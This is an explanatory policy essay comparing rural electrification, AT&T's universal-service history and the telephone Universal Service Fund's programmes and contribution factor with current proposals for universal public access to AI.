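# Universal service and rural electrification as models for universal access to AI

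## What is universal service, and why propose it for AI?

Universal service is the principle that everyone in a country should be able to get a basic service, such as electricity, post or the telephone, at a price they can afford, wherever they live. Governments have pursued it through legal duties, subsidies, cheap loans and public ownership. The best-known American cases are the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which lent money for rural power lines from 1935, and the federal Universal Service Fund (USF), which subsidises phone and internet service with charges on telecommunications companies. More recently, lawyers, computer scientists, AI companies and the South Korean government have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) should be a universal service too.

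The older schemes arose because serving rural homes costs more than serving urban ones. A telephone wire that passes hundreds of homes on a city street may pass only one over the same distance in ranching country. OECD's *Universal Service Obligations* (2004), the papers of a roundtable of competition officials, reprints three sets of estimates for California by the economists Crandall and Waverman. In the lowest set, a line cost about $106 a month in the emptiest areas and under $10 in the densest. Across all three, the rural line cost between 8 and 23 times as much as the urban one. The dollar figures are more than twenty years old, but the ratio explains why a company that seeks profit either charges the rancher the full cost or does not build. Poor households in cities are a separate case because they are cheap to reach but have little to spend.

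A universal service obligation is a legal duty to offer a defined service to everyone in an area at an affordable price, including customers who cost more to serve than they pay. Without the price requirement, as the OECD papers point out, a company could technically comply by offering a rancher a line at a price no rancher would pay.

### Four tools

People use "universal service" loosely for at least four policies, which put the money and the control in different hands.

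A universal service obligation is a duty on the supplier. A French law of 1996 named France Telecom as the responsible operator and listed what anyone could demand: basic telephone service, directory services, public pay phones and emergency calls. Such a duty doesn't specify where the money comes from, so lawmakers usually pair it with a source of funding, which in France was a levy on telephone companies.

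A government can also pay the supplier. The USF's High-Cost Fund subsidises rural providers, while its Lifeline programme assists low-income families, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Lifeline, a subsidy to the user, took up to $7 a month off a qualifying household's phone bill around 2000.

Who benefits depends on whether subsidies go to suppliers or to users. Subsidies for rural lines help rich and poor rural households alike, and some of the money comes from poor people in cities, whose lines are cheap to provide. One American study in the OECD papers found that 37.5% of the highest-income households received more from the system than they paid in.

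Finally, the public or the customers can own the supplier. An electric cooperative, for example, is a non-profit utility whose customers own it and elect its board. Ownership is the only one of the four tools that changes who runs the service, since the others change only the existing owners' duties or income.

### A cross-subsidy, and how a rival breaks it

For most of the twentieth century, the usual way to pay for a universal service obligation was a cross-subsidy, which charges some customers more than their service costs so that others can pay less. For example, a company might have 80 town customers who each cost $20 a month to serve and 20 farm customers who each cost $70. Charging everyone $30 would cover the total cost of $3,000 a month. Each town customer would pay $10 more than their service costs and each farm customer $40 less, so the $800 overpaid in town would cover the $800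 shortfall on the farms.

Now a rival opens only in the town and charges $25. The first company must still serve the farms at the same price as the town, so each customer it loses pushes that price up.

| | Town customers left | Farm customers | Monthly cost | Price that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival arrives | 80 | 20 | $3,000 | $30.00 |
| Rival takes half the town | 40 | 20 | $2,200 | $36.67 |
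| Rival takes the whole town | 0 | 20 | $1,400 | $70.00 |

The farms end up facing the $70 that the obligation was meant to spare them. Economists call this a graveyard spiral. The rival can displace the original firm even if it is less efficient, because with costs of $24 a customer it still makes a profit at $25.

The government can keep rural prices low without shutting out rivals, though established companies have long concluded that the law should do so. Suppose it collects $10 a month on every town line, whichever company runs it, and pays the $800 to whoever serves the farms. The farm price stays at $30. The rival with costs of $24 now has to charge $34 to break even and wins no customers, while a rival with costs of $15 could charge $25 and would deserve its customers. A United States submission to the same roundtable, which the FTC (2003) published, made the general point that competition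 eventually removes hidden funding, so a country that wants to keep its low rural prices has to pay for them openly.

Claims that customers are unprofitable also need testing, because the companies making them hope to be paid or protected. Under German and Danish rules, a telephone company that asked for compensation risked having the service put out to bid. According to the OECD, no company in either country had asked for it by the time of the 2003 roundtable.

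### Vail's slogan

The phrase "universal service" predates all of these subsidies and first meant something else. Theodore Vail, president of AT&T, the parent company of the Bell telephone system, introduced it in the company's annual report for 1907 as part of the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". He repeated it in every report until 1914. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, a history of the early American telephone industry, examined those reports to find out what Vail meant.

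After Bell's patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the telephone business. Bell and the independents refused to connect their networks, so a Bell subscriber could not ring a neighbour who had chosen an independent company. Anyone who needed to reach everybody had to take two telephones, an arrangement called dual service. Generally, only businesses could afford it, according to MuniNetworks, a group that writes on community broadband. In 1905, New York merchants complained of having to choose "half service or a double price".

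Vail proposed a single network run by a single company. He argued that a telephone gains value with every other telephone it can reach, and that only central control could make all the parts of the network work together. He also argued that two unconnected exchanges never really compete, because each reaches different people. He would accept regulation in return for a monopoly. He rejected the alternative of forcing rival networks to connect because he thought it would give small companies access to Bell's much larger list of subscribers.

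Vail was not promising a phone in every home. Mueller observes that if he had been, his case against competition would have failed, because everyone could see that competition was spreading telephones quickly and that Bell charged more than its competitors. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 subscribers. After a second company arrived, it paid $94 for both services and could reach 21,000.

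Mueller's account of what Vail meant by "universal service" rests on Vail's own text and is hard to dispute. His larger thesis, that competition rather than regulated monopoly spread the telephone across the country, is less secure. In his figures, which the OECD papers cite, American telephone penetration rose from 0.36% to 6.8% in 17 years of competition, while Europe, mostly without such competition, went from 0.25% to 0.70%. The contrast is striking, but Europe and America differed in more than their telephone policy.

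USAC, the company that administers the USF, gives the official account on its page *Universal Service*, which instead traces the principle to the Communications Act of 1934. Mueller regards that as a later reading of history. He dates the modern meaning, affordable service for all through subsidies, to about 1975, when telephone companies facing new competitors were warning that universal service could not survive without monopoly. Mueller calls Vail's doctrine a coherent view of what a telephone system should be and does not think Vail was cynical, but AT&T was using the phrase to defend a monopoly decades before it came to mean helping people without a phone.

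### What "access to AI" can mean

Access to AI is less clearly defined than access to a telephone line, so the proposals require a few terms to understand. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, which uses computing power each time. Suppliers measure and price inference in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word.

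The simplest form of access is a chatbot, an app or web page where a person types a question and reads a reply, often free up to some limit. Software developers need a programming interface, which lets their own programs send requests to a model, and they pay by the token. An agent acts for the user. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper addressed to G20 ministers, describes software that takes a goal, works out the steps, uses tools and continues towards a result while the person does something else. Teams of agents can use many tokens because they plan, check and retry. The last form of access is raw computing power, on which a user could run any model, including one of their own.

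A government could guarantee access to a chatbot and still leave most of what matters economically about AI out of reach. OpenAI's own position on access has broadened. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), writing as the company's head of policy, called for useful free tools for everyone but expressly excluded "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". A year later, OpenAI urged governments to put agents within reach of every person and warned that nominal access is not enough without capable systems and affordable usage.

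The same paper compares tokens to electricity, a metered input whose worth depends on what it powers. The comparison fits metering better than delivery. Once a user has an internet connection, an answer costs about as much to produce for a farm as for an office in Manhattan, so AI has little of the distance problem that made rural lines expensive. But some people still cannot pay, and AI has the added problem that a heavy user costs far more to serve than a light one. Subsidizing users therefore seems a more natural fit than subsidizing remote suppliers.

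### The proposal and the two reasons for it

The fullest version of the idea comes from Frazier (2026), who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* proposes that Congress create an AI Access Fund and a "Token Floor". The US Treasury would buy AI use in bulk from certified companies, and every American would receive a monthly allowance of tokens to spend with any of those companies. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of large frontier model providers, or from redirecting part of the existing USF. Frazier imagines a taqueria owner in Laredo whose landlord, insurer and largest competitor all use AI against her, while her free chatbot cuts out after five exchanges.

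Free choice of supplier is the important part of this design. Frazier contrasts it with "Universal Basic Compute", OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's idea that each citizen would get a monthly share of a future OpenAI model. One private company would then control everyone's share. South Korea has chosen a third approach, which combines a subsidy to suppliers with a duty. Bahk (2026) reports in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* that the government will give selected companies scarce computing chips and require them to keep essential AI functions free.

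Advocates give two reasons for such schemes, often together. The first is fairness. *Access to Generative AI* (Reslan, Malfacini and Chen, 2026) describes how a technology begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people without it can no longer take a proper part in society. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI companies trained their models largely on knowledge the public produced, so the public has a claim on the results, much as it has on the books in a public library. The paper also finds that the European Union's AI Act places duties on suppliers but guarantees citizens no right of access.

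How much a fair share of AI would help people is harder to establish. Frazier cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers 75% of the time, and suggests that tenants with such help might stand a chance against a landlord's lawyer. That may be true, but lawyers also file papers and argue in court, which the study did not test.

The other reason to propose universal service for AI is to spread power widely. Altman and Pachocki (2026) open *Built for broad benefit* with electric light reaching a rural American town. They write that access matters because OpenAI wants to empower people broadly and avoid a concentration of power in a few companies, governments or individuals.

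The two reasons can lead to different policies. Suppose one company gave everyone on Earth an excellent AI system free of charge. That would largely settle the concern about fairness, but the company could still change the terms, price or behaviour of a service on which everyone now relied. People who care mainly about control therefore ask for something other than an allowance. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) defines the right as an entitlement to shape, critique and govern AI systems. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls for public AI, meaning AI that is publicly funded or hosted, open to all and answerable to a public body. Of the four tools, fairness favours a user subsidy, while the worry about power favours ownership or at least a say in how the supplier behaves.

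Like Vail, OpenAI is arguing for universal access to something it sells. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, lists a "Right to AI" that would treat access as essential infrastructure, and OpenAI is one of the companies that would sell that access. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objects that such proposals tie the company more deeply into the economy and ask governments to pay for its expansion. Unlike Vail, who fought compulsory connection between networks, OpenAI asks governments to promote competition and to let users move their data and agents between providers. A universal service law could make these commitments conditions of the subsidy.

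## How did rural America get electricity?

In 1930, nearly nine in ten American homes in cities and villages had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did, according to *Electrifying Rural America* (2020), a history in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine, *Econ Focus*. Technology doesn't explain the gap. *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's openly proud history of its own work, reports that by 1915 engineers could send power 100 miles and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station.

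### Why the utilities stayed in town

Private companies dominated the electricity business, and they expected to lose money on farms. They estimated that a rural line cost up to $2,000 a mile. A farmer who asked for service generally had to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for construction, and then paid more for power than people in town.

Each mile of rural line also brought in very little revenue. Even in 1962, with nearly all farms connected, rural systems had 3.3 customers and $460 of yearly revenue per mile, while the larger utilities had 33.2 customers and $7,164. These figures come from the Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines—USA* (1966), an earlier edition of the same history. They imply that the average rural customer also spent less, about $140 a year compared with about $216 for the average customer of a larger utility.

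In 1923, the electricity industry's trade association organised a study at Red Wing, Minnesota, to test whether farmers would use enough electricity to justify a line. Six miles of line served 20 farms, and ten of the farmhouses got nearly every electrical device then on sale. The families reported that they were happier and got more done. But they received the electricity free, as Econ Focus notes, so the trial showed that farmers could use plenty of power, not that they would buy it.

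The utilities also had little reason to hurry. Economic historian John Neufeld, whose work Econ Focus summarises, points out that power companies competed for territory in the 1920s. By the 1930s, large holding companies had bought many of them. A company with no rival nearby could put off serving the countryside.

Morris Cooke, an engineer who advised New York State's power authority, doubted the companies' cost estimates. He and a small staff added up the labour and materials needed for a rural line, and in 1933 they concluded that it should cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the utilities claimed.

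### A relief agency becomes a lender

*Executive Order 7037* (Roosevelt, 1935) created the REA on 11 May 1935 as part of a programme to relieve unemployment, and required it to hire people on relief where practicable. The agency had $100 million, which it could lend or give away. Cooke, its first Administrator, insisted on lending, and wanted skilled workers because untrained men could not safely build power lines. In August, *Executive Order 7130* (Roosevelt, 1935) made the REA a lender to private companies, cooperatives and public bodies. It still required 90% of project workers to come from the relief rolls, but let the REA waive this rule.

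Cooke first hoped to lend to the private utilities. A committee representing most of the industry offered to use the whole $100 million. It also told him that very few farms lacked electricity they needed for major work, when 89% of farms had none. The committee thought farmers could afford the rates but not the wiring and appliances. Cooke declined the offer. He had applications from cooperatives and public bodies, and the few from power companies proposed rural rates he thought far too high.

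Accounts of the breakdown differ. Econ Focus reports that the utilities' plan exceeded the budget and reached too few people. It also quotes the economic historian Carl Kitchens, who says the companies would not accept the restrictions in the loan offers. The magazine Asterisk puts more weight on the companies' belief that poor farmers could never repay the cost of a line. These explanations may all be true. A company that had to charge low rates to scattered customers would have seen little profit even with cheap loans.

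Cooke's next idea was to lend to city-owned utilities, but state law often kept them from serving areas outside city limits. Illinois, for example, allowed only extensions of less than half a mile, and a court in Washington State blocked rural service unless the city's utility was running a surplus. The remaining option was to lend to farmers' cooperatives. Farmers already had more than 10,700 cooperatives in 1935, mostly for buying supplies and selling crops, although only 33 electric cooperatives had existed in 1930. Three of the REA's first four loans, made in July 1935, went to cooperatives, and the other went to the city of Dayton, Tennessee.

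Congress strengthened the agency with the Rural Electrification Act of May 1936, which provided $410 million over ten years, according to *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (Smith, 2026). The Act defined rural areas as those outside towns of more than 1,500 people, and it limited loans to projects serving people without electricity from a central generating station. It also required the REA to give preference to public bodies and non-profit groups. Private companies could still apply, but many thought the REA's limits on rates would make projects unprofitable. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) found that about 90% of the money went to cooperatives.

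### What the loans cost

A cooperative could borrow for up to 25 years. The interest rate followed the rate on the government's own long-term debt and ranged from 2.46% to 3% before 1944. Kitchens and Fishback put the usual rate for such a loan at 6%.

The Administrator had to certify that each loan had adequate security and that the borrower could repay it on time. The electrical equipment served as collateral. If a cooperative failed, its members could lose the line and their $5 membership fees, but not their farms. The *Rural Electrification Act of 1936*, in the U.S. Department of Agriculture's annotated text, also barred borrowers from selling what they had built with a loan until they had repaid it, unless the REA agreed.

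A rough calculation shows how much the interest rate mattered compared with construction costs. Suppose three customers share a mile of line, repay the loan in equal yearly instalments, and pay separately for power and upkeep.

| Cost of a mile of line | Loan | Monthly charge per customer for the line |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (utilities' estimate) | 25 years at 6% | $4.35 |
| $2,000 | 25 years at 3% | $3.19 |
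| $825 (REA average by 1939) | 25 years at 6% | $1.79 |
| $825 | 25 years at 3% | $1.32 |
| $825 | 35 years at 2% | $0.92 |

Cheap credit alone would have cut the charge by about a quarter, and cheap construction alone would have cut it by more than half. For comparison, one cooperative member's whole electricity bill in the early years was $5 a month.

The last row uses the terms of the Pace Act of 1944. That law gave the REA permanent authority to lend, lengthened its loans to 35 years and set a flat rate of 2% on old and new loans, whatever the government paid to borrow. At 1939 construction costs, a charge of $1.32 a month would now repay the loan for a line with about two customers a mile instead of three. Congress then authorised $550 million of lending for 1946 and 1947, more than it had planned for the REA's first decade.

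### How farmers formed a cooperative

The REA lent money for the lines but did not build or own them. John Carmody, who succeeded Cooke in 1937, made it clear that rural people had to start their own projects. They had to incorporate as a cooperative, elect directors, find a lawyer and an engineer, sign up customers and persuade the REA that the project could repay its loan. Each member had one vote, however much electricity they used.

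In 1939, ten men in one western state placed a newspaper advertisement inviting "all who want electricity" to the county courthouse. So many people came that the meeting moved to a larger hall. An REA representative explained that members would pay $5 each and that the agency would probably approve a loan if the organisers found three members for every mile of line. The ten men later spread road maps on a kitchen table, marked members' homes, and sketched a route past as many other homes as they could. Then they visited the households along it in pairs.

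Many farmers hesitated. Some feared debt to the government, and others had watched farm cooperatives fail in the 1920s. The $5 fee was also an obstacle, and an organiser in South Carolina sometimes accepted $2 in cash and a promise of the other $3.

Many states had no law under which an electric cooperative could form, so the REA's lawyers drafted a model law in 1937. By 1940, 23 states had passed such laws. The model exempted cooperatives from oversight by the state commissions that regulated private utilities, on the theory that customers who own their supplier will keep it honest. Smith disputes that this is true of today's cooperatives.

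Cooperatives then needed landowners' permission to put poles on their property. The REA refused to let cooperatives pay their own members for this permission, so volunteers had to ask for it farm by farm. By 1941 they had collected more than a million signed easements. One man who had repeatedly refused gave in after an REA engineer drove him to a dentist to have a tooth pulled and took him home.

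According to Kitchens and Fishback, a typical project used a $230,000 loan to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers. That is roughly three customers per mile and less than $300 per customer.

The cooperatives owned their lines, but most bought electricity wholesale instead of generating it, often from the same private companies that had declined to serve their members. This electricity was their largest operating cost. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) would not lend until a cooperative had a wholesale price low enough to make the project financially viable. If no supplier offered about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the agency could finance a generating plant instead, but it rarely had to. Such plants accounted for less than 4% of its loans in the first five years. According to the REA, suggesting a new plant was sometimes enough to bring the private price down. The cooperatives'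 bargaining position depended on a federal lender that could pay for an alternative.

Members repaid the loan through their monthly bills. To save on staff, most cooperatives let members read their own meters, and some also let them calculate what they owed. At harvest, thousands of farmers paid $30 to $60 in advance. In 1953, a cooperative in Henry County, Indiana, became the first to pay off its debt. At the end of 1964, only one of the REA's electric borrowers was more than 30 days late on its payments.

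### A cheaper line

Cooke was right that the companies overestimated costs. REA-financed projects averaged $941 a mile by the end of 1936 and less than $825 by 1939.

Much of the saving came from accepting that a farm line would carry less power than a city line. REA engineers used stronger wire that could span longer distances, so a mile needed about 18 poles instead of 30. They left off the usual crossarms and mounted the hardware vertically on the pole. The agency also standardised parts and bought them in bulk.

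The construction crews worked like a moving assembly line. A truck drove slowly along the route while a boy in the back measured with a rope and threw out a wooden stake every 300 feet. One crew dug the holes, and others followed to fit the hardware, raise the poles, string the wire and connect the houses. A contractor could finish three miles on a good day.

Such light lines clearly survived severe weather, although critics could reasonably have doubted that they would last. In the winter of 1938, the worst sleet storm on local record brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles in eastern Iowa. The lines financed by the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) had one broken pole and 200 breaks in the wire, though another 17 miles of poles fell over intact. The REA took this as vindication, but a comparison with the utilities' heavier power lines would have been a better test than one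 with telephone lines.

### Creating customers

The utilities had been right that a line was of little use to a farm family that could not afford to wire the house or buy anything to plug in. A cooperative whose members used only a few light bulbs also could not repay its loan, so in 1936 Congress let the REA lend for wiring, plumbing and appliances. These loans could last no more than five years, or two thirds of the equipment's expected life if that was shorter.

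Wiring a farm cost about $70 on average, and the REA cut this to about $55 by arranging for homes to be wired in groups. Manufacturers worked with the agency to sell a package of nine light fixtures, enough for a six-room house, for about $18.

The economists Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, cited in Econ Focus, concluded that credit for wiring and appliances was crucial to the success of American rural electrification and that programmes elsewhere had suffered without it. Yet the REA lent only about $46.5 million for these purposes in its first 30 years, while its total advances had passed $1 billion by 1949. Either this small amount of credit had a large effect or most families found the money elsewhere.

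People also had to learn what electricity could do. Some kept their sockets plugged because they thought electricity might leak out. One woman wrote to ask the REA Administrator how to turn off her bedroom light, because nobody had told her about the switch. The REA hired two women in 1935 to plan lessons on using electricity, published leaflets on running costs, and sent teams of specialists to homes and schools.

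In 1938 the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) started a travelling show, known as the REA circus, that visited 20 states. In a tent with 1,000 seats, staff cooked meals on electric stoves and demonstrated motors and heaters for young chickens. Asterisk describes the tour as part lesson and part sales campaign, because every extra customer helped spread the fixed cost of the line.

Within a year of getting power, 84% of the members of one project had bought irons and radios, and 63% had washing machines. Only 20% had refrigerators and 16% had electric water pumps. At the end of 1939, average use on REA-financed lines was about 50 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to run a 100-watt bulb for 500 hours. By 1951, the average farm on these lines used 146 kilowatt-hours a month. The growth supports the REA's expectation that demand would follow supply, although it took more than a decade and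 a great deal of persuasion.

### Spite lines and area coverage

Private utilities fought the cooperatives from the start. Kitchens and Fishback report that companies sent people to organising meetings to ask loaded questions about what would happen to farmers if a loan went bad. The companies also bought newspaper advertisements, lobbied for high taxes on cooperatives, and sponsored professors to tell farmers that the idea could not work. The REA answered with propaganda of its own, including *Power and the Land*, a scripted film that it promoted as a documentary.

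The most damaging tactic was the "spite line". When farmers announced a cooperative, a utility would quickly run a line to the best customers in the area. In most states, regulations kept cooperatives out of territory that a private company already served, so one short line could close off a whole district.

Even without such a rule, the tactic could make a cooperative impossible to finance. Suppose organisers plan 250 miles of line for 800 customers, or 3.2 a mile. A utility then takes the 200 customers along the busiest 30 miles. The remaining 600 are spread over 220 miles, at 2.7 a mile, which is below the three a mile that the REA looked for. A rival who opens only in town creates the same problem, but here the utility could take the best customers before the cooperative had built anything.

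The REA's goal was area coverage, the rule that a subsidised supplier must serve everyone in its territory, not only the profitable customers. Revenue from dense stretches of line would help pay for sparse ones. At first this was only an aspiration, because each line had to cover its own costs, and early cooperatives also left people out. One Georgia farmer learned that he lived too far from the line and would have to pay $165 for an extension. He spent $50 to roll his house across the fields instead, and came back a week later with the $5 to join.

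The Pace Act made fuller coverage affordable. In 1946, the REA approved its first loans for sparsely populated parts of the Great Plains and the West, and from January 1950 its loan contracts included a pledge of area coverage. The pledge bound the cooperatives but not their competitors, and in the 1960s the cooperatives were still seeking legal protection for their territories.

War shortages almost stopped construction from 1942, and 2.5 million farm families still had no electricity in 1947. Most of the remaining gap closed within ten years.

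| Date | Share of US farms with electricity |
|---|---|
| 1925 | 3.2% |
| 1930 | 10% |
| 1935 | 10.9% |
| June 1940 | more than 30% |
| July 1942 | 38.3% |
| 1945 | nearly half |
| June 1950 | more than 77% |
| June 1952 | 88% |
| June 1957 | 95% |

The figures for 1925 and 1930 come from Kitchens and Fishback, the 1945 figure comes from Asterisk, and the rest come from the Rural Electrification Administration. The sources differ for some years; Kitchens and Fishback, for example, put the share above 90% as early as 1950.

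In the mid-1960s, REA borrowers served slightly more than half of the country's electrified farms, and other suppliers served the rest. Private companies built many rural lines once cooperatives threatened to take the territory. Some of these were "spite lines", built to block the cooperatives, but they still brought power to the farms they reached.

In October 1949, Congress extended the programme to telephones and wrote an area coverage requirement into the law. Ali, in *The Legacy of the Rural Electrification Act*, calls the telephone programme immensely successful and notes that the share of farms with a telephone rose from 25% in 1940 to 65% in 1959. The loans can't account for all of that increase, since they began nearly halfway through the period.

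### A separate law for the holding companies

The REA gave farmers a new kind of supplier, but it did not change who owned the existing utilities. Congress addressed ownership in the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which Roosevelt signed in August 1935.

A holding company exists to own controlling shares in other companies. By stacking several of them, an investor could control a large business with little money. For example, $1 million buys half of a $2 million company, whose only asset is half of a $4 million company, which owns half of an $8 million utility. With slightly more than half at each level, the investor controls the whole utility for about an eighth of its value. Losses multiply in the same way. The collapse of one such group, Middle West Utilities, helped turn the public against the industry. Asterisk reports that such failures wiped out the savings of hundreds of thousands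 of shareholders.

The Act made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market. It generally limited each group to one connected system and allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above an operating utility. Over the next two decades, the Commission forced the large groups to sell or separate much of what they owned.

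None of this depended on whether a company served farms. Congress treated concentrated ownership as a separate problem that cheap loans for rural lines would not solve. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

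## How does the telephone universal service fund work?

The REA began lending money for rural telephone lines in 1949, but for most of the twentieth century, much of the help for customers who were expensive to serve came from other customers' phone bills. The Universal Service Fund (USF) still raises money this way, although the charge has been explicit since 1996.

### The subsidy inside AT&T's prices

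AT&T and the smaller telephone companies were regulated monopolies. State regulators and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934, oversaw their prices. According to the Supreme Court in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the regulators set long-distance prices above cost to keep local service cheap, and they had businesses subsidise homes and cities subsidise the countryside. In the Court's example, a large New York brokerage firm's long-distance calls helped pay for the local service of homeowners in Fishkill, a town up the Hudson.

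This subsidy did not appear on any bill, so the brokerage could not tell how much of its money went to Fishkill. The arrangement depended on the brokerage having nowhere else to buy long-distance calls.

In 1969 the FCC let MCI, then a small Washington company, compete with AT&T by sending calls over microwave radio links. MCI and others later sold long-distance service well below AT&T's prices, according to a Congressional Research Service information packet (1984). They could undercut AT&T without being more efficient because their prices, unlike AT&T's, did not have to support local service. Each call that moved to them reduced that support. In the 1970s AT&T pressed Congress for a law that would have all but outlawed its new rivals.

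AT&T's break-up in the early 1980s separated its long-distance business from the local companies, and the FCC began to make some of the subsidy visible. It charged long-distance carriers and paid the proceeds to companies serving high-cost places. It also started the Lifeline discount. But much of the support stayed hidden in prices until 1996.

### What section 254 changed

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to increase competition in the telephone business. Competition would also have eroded the remaining hidden subsidies, so Section 254 of the Act replaced them with open payments. Every carrier that provides interstate telecommunications service must contribute "on an equitable and nondiscriminatory basis", and the FCC must spend the money on universal service.

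Congress wrote the section to help low-income customers, rural and other high-cost areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Under it, rural customers should get services and prices "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. The FCC uses tests in the statute to decide which services qualify, and it can update the list as technology changes.

Congress required support to be "sufficient" but did not set a rate or a budget, so the FCC works out what the programmes will cost and charges carriers enough to cover it. The money does not pass through the yearly appropriations that fund most agencies. This protects the programmes from budget fights, but it also lets the charge rise without a vote in Congress.

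A new long-distance company pays the same percentage as an old one, so it can no longer win customers just by avoiding the subsidy. Customers can still avoid the charge by switching to a service it does not cover, and this has turned out to be the fund's main weakness.

The FCC delegates the fund's daily work to the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit corporation owned by an association of carriers. USAC bills the companies, pays out the money and forecasts what the programmes will need. Its board includes managers from AT&T, Charter and Lumen, along with the head of the school superintendents' association, a state library manager and a consumer lawyer. Running the fund cost about $265 million in 2025, or roughly 3% of the support it approved.

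### The four programmes

The spending figures below, in billions of dollars, come from USAC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and show the support USAC approved each year.

| Programme | What it pays for | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Phone and internet networks in rural and other expensive areas | 4.32 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| E-Rate | Discounts on connections for schools and libraries | 2.46 | 2.61 | 2.38 |
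| Lifeline | Monthly discounts for low-income households | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Rural Health Care | Connections for rural hospitals and clinics | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Total | | 8.12 | 8.59 | 8.45 |

The High Cost program receives more than half of the money and pays it to carriers through more than 15 separate funds. Under the newer funds, a company receives a set monthly payment and must offer broadband at a required speed. If it provides fixed broadband, it must also connect a specific number of locations by interim and final deadlines. It reports the location of each home or business it has connected, and USAC checks a random sample. In 2025, nearly 1,000 carriers also tested their networks' speed and delay at about 41,000 customers' premises. By September of that year, carriers had reported nearly 10 million connected locations, almost 3 million of them with speeds of a gigabit per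 second or more.

Lifeline takes up to $9.25 a month off a qualifying household's phone or internet bill, and up to $34.25 on qualifying Tribal lands. The household never handles the money. Lifeline had just over 8 million subscribers at the end of 2025, more than a quarter of them in California.

E-Rate gives schools and libraries a discount on their connections, which is larger in rural and low-income areas. Rural Health Care lowers the price of a clinic's connection to roughly what a city hospital would pay, so patients can see distant specialists by video. It is the smallest of the four programmes, but its spending grew by 28% between 2023 and 2025.

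High Cost received almost five times as much as Lifeline in 2025, although it helps rich and poor rural households alike.

### How the FCC sets the charge

Each quarter, the FCC calculates a contribution factor, the percentage of assessable revenue that a company must pay into the fund:

contribution factor = projected spending for the quarter ÷ projected assessable revenue

For the last quarter of 2025, USAC projected spending of $2.25 billion, and the contribution factor was 38.1%. Dividing the spending by the factor gives a contribution base (assessable revenue) of about $5.9 billion. The true base was a little smaller, because the FCC adjusts both the spending and the revenue when it calculates the factor. The steps below follow the FCC's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2025 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025).

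| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with USAC's projected spending | $2.253 billion |
| Subtract $100 million of unused E-Rate money | $2.153 billion needed |
| Add up the revenue that carriers expect to collect | $7.870 billion |
| Subtract the $2.153 billion needed | $5.717 billion |
| Subtract 1% for contributions that companies fail to pay | $5.660 billion |
| Divide $2.153 billion by $5.660 billion | 38.05%, rounded up to 38.1% |

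The fourth step keeps carriers from owing contributions on the money they collect for the fund. Carriers collect most of their contributions from customers, so their expected revenue includes money owed to the fund. USAC discounts each company's bill to offset this. A company that expects $100 million in revenue, including what it collects for the fund, pays about $27.6 million instead of $38.1 million.

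The revenue forecasts come from the carriers. For the last quarter of 2026, 3,191 carriers filed them, and USAC estimated revenue for another 199 that had not. The smallest companies are exempt. Because a company could delay payment by forecasting too little revenue, USAC compares the forecasts with actual revenue each year. A company that forecast too little pays the difference at the average of that year's two highest factors, while one that forecast too much gets a refund at the average of the two lowest.

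Once the FCC has published a factor, it has 14 days to change it, or the factor takes effect. The Supreme Court upheld this system in 2025. But in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), the Fifth Circuit threw out the 38.1% factor because Congress had never authorised the FCC to create USAC.

The contribution factor is due to reach 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027, according to *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (Neenan, 2026). A carrier may not add more to a bill than the factor allows, so the most it could add to $10 of assessable charges is $4.83. It may also add less or absorb the cost itself. *Bridging the Gap* (Dine and Panjwani, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, finds that 82% of contributing companies pass the charge on.

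The $10 is usually only part of the bill. If a $60 mobile plan includes $10 of interstate calling and $50 of internet data and other services, the $4.83 is about 8% of the plan's price. Dine and Panjwani rightly warn against reading the factor as a tax rate on everything a customer buys, although it comes close to that for someone who mainly buys long-distance calls.

### Why the factor keeps rising

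| Quarter | Contribution factor | Most it could add to $10 of assessable charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 7% | $0.70 |
| First quarter of 2022 | 25.2% | $2.52 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | about 34.5% | $3.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 38.1% | $3.81 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 37.0% | $3.70 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 38.8% | $3.88 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 42% | $4.20 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 48.3% | $4.83 |

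The 2001 and 2024 figures come from Sanyal's *Modernizing the Universal Service Fund*, an article for the Internet Society with contributions from Brattle Group economists. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026).

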